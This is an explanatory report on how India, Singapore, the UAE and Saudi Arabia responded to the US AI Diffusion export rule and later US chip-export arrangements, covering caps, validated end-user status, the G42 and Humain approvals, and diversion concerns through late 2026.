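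With the promised addition, the chips that companies offered through the program total about 58,000, but many of them would have used little or none of the cap of 50,000 H100s. Providers had installed 14,461 before the rule was due to apply, and the pool included weaker hardware. *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), from India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, listed Nvidia's A100, L40S and L4 and Intel's Gaudi 2 alongside the H100 and H200. The ten companies that qualified as providers in January 2025 could also have imported a combined total of about 17,000 H100s a year without counting toward the cap, if each had used its full small-order allowance.

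The promised 20,000 chips would have taken up 40% of the cap if they were H100s, but 91% if they were B200s. However, 20,000 B200s do more than twice the work of 20,000 H100s, so switching to newer chips would not have reduced the amount of computing India could buy. The executive's other point, about growing demand, was stronger.

Private plans were much larger. Reliance, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, had announced a 3-gigawatt data-center campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat, which CSIS said would be the largest in the world. An H100 draws very roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Even the 320,000 H100s allowed to an NVEU would have filled only about a fifth of the site, and the basic cap about a thirtieth. Reliance might not have filled the campus by 2027 anyway, but it could not have planned to do so under the rule.

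Sahu and Rao also thought it implausible that an Indian company would get NVEU status without assurances between the Indian and US governments. They warned that American security standards could strain smaller Indian operators. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* called the rule a bad idea and cited the objection that it used one policy instrument, export controls, to pursue several objectives.

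### The TRUST initiative and after

On 13 February 2025, while the rule was still due to take effect, Donald Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the TRUST initiative on strategic technology. They promised a roadmap for building more American AI infrastructure in India, including by removing constraints on financing and power. Bean called that commitment "totally incongruent" with the AI Diffusion rule. At the April meeting, participants generally agreed that the rule needed revision in light of TRUST, although Chaudhuri and Mohanty still considered the rule's security rationale sound. They recommended basing the caps on a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States, criteria that would have favored India.

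The United States dropped the rule for everyone a month later, which made India's argument moot. The repeal relieved Indian cloud companies, but India still faced a chip shortage and other obstacles that would have held it back under any American export rule. In February 2026 the opposition MP Raghav Chadha told parliament that the biggest bottleneck was the rising cost of processors and their global supply, as the Free Press Journal reported in *GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion*. A parliamentary committee also listed hardware costs, supply delays, and power and water use as obstacles, according to *Parliamentary panel recommends MeitY should seek expert views on GPU plans*.

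By June 2026, India was worried about access to AI models as well as chips. In talks alongside a summit of the Pax Silica coalition in Washington, it told American officials that sudden export restrictions could cut Indian users off from advanced AI systems they had come to depend on. Patel's *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* described this as a request for greater predictability. ANI's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout* reported that the two governments were also discussing the release of Anthropic models. According to Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access*, Nvidia's reported vetting of customers was expected to slow Indian chip purchases rather than reduce them.

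### Singapore works within the rule

Singapore's government planned to work within Tier 2. On 18 February 2025 the opposition MP Jamus Lim asked whether the government aimed to move Singapore into Tier 1, and what the United States required for that. Tan answered that Washington had communicated no specific requirements. He said the objective was "adequate access" to computing power for local and international companies, according to *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. The government would help American cloud companies operate as UVEUs and support local firms that applied to become NVEUs.

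Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the same session that Singapore was in Tier 2 "in good company with about 150 other countries". He would not say whether the number of chips was a constraint because he did not want to weaken Singapore's negotiating position (*Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). So the lack of a public protest does not show that the government was content.

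Singapore raised the matter privately in trade talks. In April 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong was negotiating with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over pharmaceutical tariffs while trying to keep access to advanced AI chips, according to Reuters' *Singapore negotiating for US concessions on pharmaceuticals, chips* (2025). Lutnick told Gan he was concerned about chip controls "not just to Singapore, but generally".

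### Nvidia's bills and the server case

American suspicion of Singapore had grown after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a powerful AI model in January 2025. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Nvidia's accounts seemed to support this, since 22% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2024 came from customers billed there.

Ministers replied that chips billed to Singapore were not necessarily shipped there. Tan said that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter came from products physically shipped to Singapore, and that international companies commonly centralize their billing in hubs like Singapore. Many customers used Singaporean entities to buy chips for products bound for the United States and other Western countries, according to the *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) from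 Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore.

This explains the gap between billing and deliveries, but it does not prove that every chip delivered elsewhere reached a lawful buyer. Even 1% of Nvidia's revenue is a large amount. Lim told parliament that Nvidia had taken in $91 billion over nine months, so 1% was about $300 million a quarter, enough to buy about 12,000 H100s at the $25,000 price that CSIS's figures imply. At that rate, Singapore could have used up the country cap in little more than a year if American cloud companies' chips had counted toward it.

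Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud in late February 2025. The cases reportedly concerned restricted Nvidia chips (WorldECR, 2025). The Diplomat's *Singapore's Extra Large Order of Chips* (2025) described a $250 million order from a data center in Singapore for American servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers then went to a customer in Malaysia. The affair came up in Gan's call with Lutnick.

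The choice of charge fits Tan's statement to parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls but would act against companies that used deception to evade them. In January, Siew (2025) had predicted in *US AI chip controls could force "neutral" countries like Singapore to tighten rules* that such countries would have to accept tighter American controls in return for chips. Singapore moved some way in that direction in April, when the Ministry of Trade and Industry and the customs service warned businesses not to use their association with Singapore to get around foreign controls. The ministry would also consider measures to preserve companies' access to American chips once the AI Diffusion rule applied, according to WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025). The ministry's *Written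 reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* later noted that a second advisory followed in June.

### The November 2026 rule

Despite these steps, BIS included Singapore on the list of places with a high risk of diversion that it published on 19 November 2026. The list has five places, whereas in February 2025 Balakrishnan could point to about 150 countries in the same position as Singapore.

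The new license requirement for Singapore exempts American-owned recipients, so its effect on data-center investment depends on who is building. American cloud companies, the largest source of demand, are better off than under the AI Diffusion rule because they can expand there without its 7% limit. Singaporean banks, universities and cloud providers need a license, as do European and Japanese companies building there.

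The other new restriction covers data centers that supply Chinese companies with a significant volume of computing power, even if the data centers are American-owned. That gives operators in Singapore a reason to turn away large Chinese customers. Operators in India have the same reason, although India is not on the high-risk list.

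## How did the UAE and Saudi Arabia seek access beyond the caps?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated for chips directly with Washington, and neither is known to have formally protested the AI Diffusion rule. They had more to offer than most Tier 2 countries: cheap energy, large state funds and state-backed companies ready to buy. The main Emirati buyer is G42, Abu Dhabi's AI group. Its Saudi counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs.

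Washington feared that China would get the chips or be able to use them. One specific reason was G42's past ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for a Georgetown University research center.

### The Microsoft-G42 model

G42 had started to separate itself from China before the rule existed. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, this is a contract between the companies, though both governments were consulted. It required G42 to check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities, with a joint committee reviewing compliance every quarter. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes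 in Chinese technology companies, steps that, according to Chavez, the contract did not require.

That September the US government approved chip exports to a facility that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers. According to Microsoft (2025), licenses from the Biden years let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. That equals about 6,800 H100s by the rule's measure, or about a seventh of the country cap.

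Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said the AI Diffusion rule turned the Microsoft-G42 deal "into a general framework". *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali, 2025) quoted him the day after the rule was announced and reported that some experts saw good news in it for the Gulf, because it tried to clarify a complex buying process. But Winter-Levy added that Washington might use the same leverage to extract geopolitical concessions.

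The partnership with Microsoft had a limit for G42, because the 2024 safeguards appear to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs. In the rule's terms, the deal was closer to an American Universal Validated End User (UVEU) building data centers in the UAE than to an Emirati National Validated End User (NVEU) buying chips for itself.

### Did any Gulf company become an NVEU?

No Gulf company is publicly known to have received NVEU status before BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. Five months later, Chavez found no public report of validated end-user status for any of the four large Gulf projects the paper covers. It is unclear whether any company applied.

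The UAE and Saudi Arabia had little time to seek access beyond the caps. The rule was four months old when BIS abandoned it, and Humain launched that same month. On the stricter reading of the text, G42 would also have had to wait for the UAE government to reach an arrangement with Washington.

### The pledge and the May 2025 agreements

In March 2025, while the rule was still due to take effect, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The Commerce Department later reportedly pushed the UAE to deliver the promised investments before approving any chip sales, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis critical of the administration's Gulf policy.

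Donald Trump visited the Gulf in May, just after his administration dropped the rule. The United States and the UAE announced an AI Acceleration Partnership and a 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

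According to press reports, a preliminary agreement linked to the visit would allow 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year into the UAE. About 100,000 of them would go to G42 each year, and 400,000 to American companies building in the country. Chavez expected the licenses to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights, but the deal's duration and final total were uncertain.

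Saudi Arabia's agreements that month were mainly between companies. According to Nvidia, Humain planned to buy "several hundred thousand" chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Humain would operate these chips itself. Amazon and Humain also announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in a separate "AI Zone", where Amazon would run the cloud. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no Saudi equivalent of the UAE's framework with Washington.

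### Waiting for licenses

After the AI Diffusion rule ended, the 2023 license requirement still applied to chips shipped to the Gulf. American companies received licenses first. In September 2025 Microsoft obtained licenses to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s to the UAE. BIS also licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Stargate UAE after months of reported delays, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*.

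G42 and Humain did not get approval until 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that both could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The statement does not make clear whether they had to share that number, but Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, that the department approved 35,000 for each. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the companies.

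Those requirements were not public. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supported the approvals, urged the department to publish them so that companies would know what they had to do. The secrecy was a drawback of the bilateral route, in which G42 and Humain negotiated their terms in private. The AI Diffusion rule had set out in detail what an NVEU must do.

The secrecy also made the motives harder to judge. Just Security pointed out that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not show that the purchase influenced the decision.

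In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington welcomed the approval as "another milestone". G42 was already asking for more chips. Talal Al Kaissi, who represented the company in dealings with the Commerce Department, said the campus was "going to require a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). The Middle East Institute estimated that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, about a third of Stargate UAE's first phase.

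### Did the deals give more than the rule would have?

The November approvals allowed each company more computing power than the basic cap allowed its entire country, but less than a single NVEU could have imported by 2027. Each GB300 processor counts as 60,000 TPP at its 4-bit speed, the figure the rule would have used, so 35,000 of them come to 2,100 million TPP, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s.

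That overstates their practical advantage over older chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, noted that most AI training probably did not yet use 4-bit calculation and that leading developers more commonly used 8-bit. At 8-bit speed, each GB300 has a TPP of about 40,000, which gives the approval a total TPP of 1,400 million.

| Limit under the AI Diffusion rule | Million TPP | 35,000 GB300s, 4-bit | 35,000 GB300s, 8-bit |
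|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 | 2.7 times the limit | 1.8 times |
| Country cap, doubled | 1,580 | 1.3 times | 0.9 times |
| One NVEU, end of 2025 | 1,583 | 1.3 times | 0.9 times |
| One NVEU, 2027 | 5,064 | 0.4 times | 0.3 times |

By the rule's count, G42 received about a third more than it could have imported as an NVEU at the end of 2025. But an NVEU's ceiling would have kept rising without further negotiation, reaching about 84,400 GB300s in 2027, more than twice what Washington approved in November. Without NVEU status, G42 would have competed with every other Emirati buyer for a national quota of 13,200.

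The reported UAE agreement would allow far more chips than the rule. G42's share of 100,000 chips a year would come to 6,000 million TPP, more than one NVEU could have accumulated in total by 2027. Under their 7% limit, the American companies would have needed the equivalent of 5.7 million GB300s worldwide to place 400,000 in the UAE, and the agreement reportedly allowed them another 400,000 each year.

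### Announced, approved and delivered

Confirmed deliveries are much smaller than the announcements, and two of the three buyers have given no number.

| Buyer | Announced or reported plan | Approved in 2025 | Confirmed as delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Further expansion through 2029 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s, under earlier licenses |
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | A "first batch", number not given |
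| Humain | 600,000 chips over three years | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Some Blackwell chips, number not given |

Humain said in November 2025 that it would deploy 600,000 Nvidia chips at sites in both Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Only some of those chips would be Saudi imports, and the ones installed in the United States would need no export license.

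Humain received its first Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. On 8 May 2026 Al Otaiba announced that the UAE had received a first batch and that more chips were coming, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Just Security wrote that G42 had received only that batch by July, eight months after the approval.

Data centers in the Gulf faced the risk of attack as well as licensing limits. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Before the war, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt site in about 22 months, slightly faster than the United States. Just Security estimated that even a six-month construction delay, with moderately higher building and insurance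 costs, would probably make a data center in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, was updated on 18 November 2026 and listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in operation. It projected that the first 200 megawatts would start up on 1 December, but its latest satellite image was a year old, so the projection is weak evidence that the site opened on time.

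### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

In July 2026 the UAE obtained uncapped chip access for named buyers, which neither the AI Diffusion rule nor the November approvals had offered. A new BIS rule moved the country from Country Group D:4 to the partner group A:5. This would normally have ended the general license requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients.

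The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three kinds:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list, so a listed company cannot use it to import chips for an unlisted one. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

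G42's place on the list is temporary. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by the April deadline, they will have to apply again, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* explains. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The UAE's leading AI company would then keep its access by changing ownership, a much larger concession than the AI Diffusion rule required of an NVEU.

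According to the law firm Covington, BIS built this arrangement partly on the AI Diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement, which was still in the regulations and let BIS keep controlling the most powerful chips going to unlisted UAE buyers.

### Objections in Congress

Members of Congress echoed warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China, according to Just Security. Their concern covers both the risk that someone could move the chips to China and the risk that a Chinese company could use them over the internet while they stayed in Abu Dhabi. These risks need different safeguards.

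Physical diversion is easier to check than remote use. Nvidia's GB300 systems hold 72 processors in a rack, so 35,000 processors would fill fewer than 500 racks, which an inspector could count. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with local authorities. Counting racks would not detect remote use, so the safeguard there has to be a record of who is using the computing power.

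The administration answered that American officials would have such a record. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to a "common operating picture" that would assure American policymakers nobody was accessing its clusters improperly, The National reported. American operators are a further safeguard. OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE, and American companies would receive four-fifths of the chips in the reported UAE agreement. This argument is weaker for the systems that G42 or Humain run themselves.

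The July rule also weakened the assurance about conditions. Just Security objected that the limits on remote Chinese access were written into export licenses, which G42 no longer needs. This is largely right about the license terms, but some controls remain. Covington notes that listed companies still need a license to supply chips to firms with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, or to train models for those firms for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

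BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies addresses the remote-access problem directly, but it would not take effect for 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Its effect on G42 depends on how the rule interacts with the July exemption. That exemption overrides the general license requirement for the UAE but not the separate restrictions on particular uses and users.

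That month Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass a group of chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defense bill. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Gulf governments were worried about slower approvals. The bills cover chip exports generally, so they are not evidence of a vote against the Gulf deals.

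### Saudi Arabia in late 2026

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's July rule. It remains among the countries that need licenses, and Humain depends on approvals like the one it received in November 2025. Just Security expected the kingdom to seek the same treatment as the UAE and doubted that Washington could keep favoring one over the other.

In October 2026 Humain announced that it would install about 27,000 Nvidia processors, using up to 84 megawatts, with the first due by the end of the year and large-scale deployment from mid-2027, according to Hancock. That is fewer than the 35,000 approved the year before, but the approval counts GB300-equivalents, so more powerful chips would use it up faster. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Having this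 customer may help Humain argue for more licenses, although the chips would still be in a Saudi company's data center.
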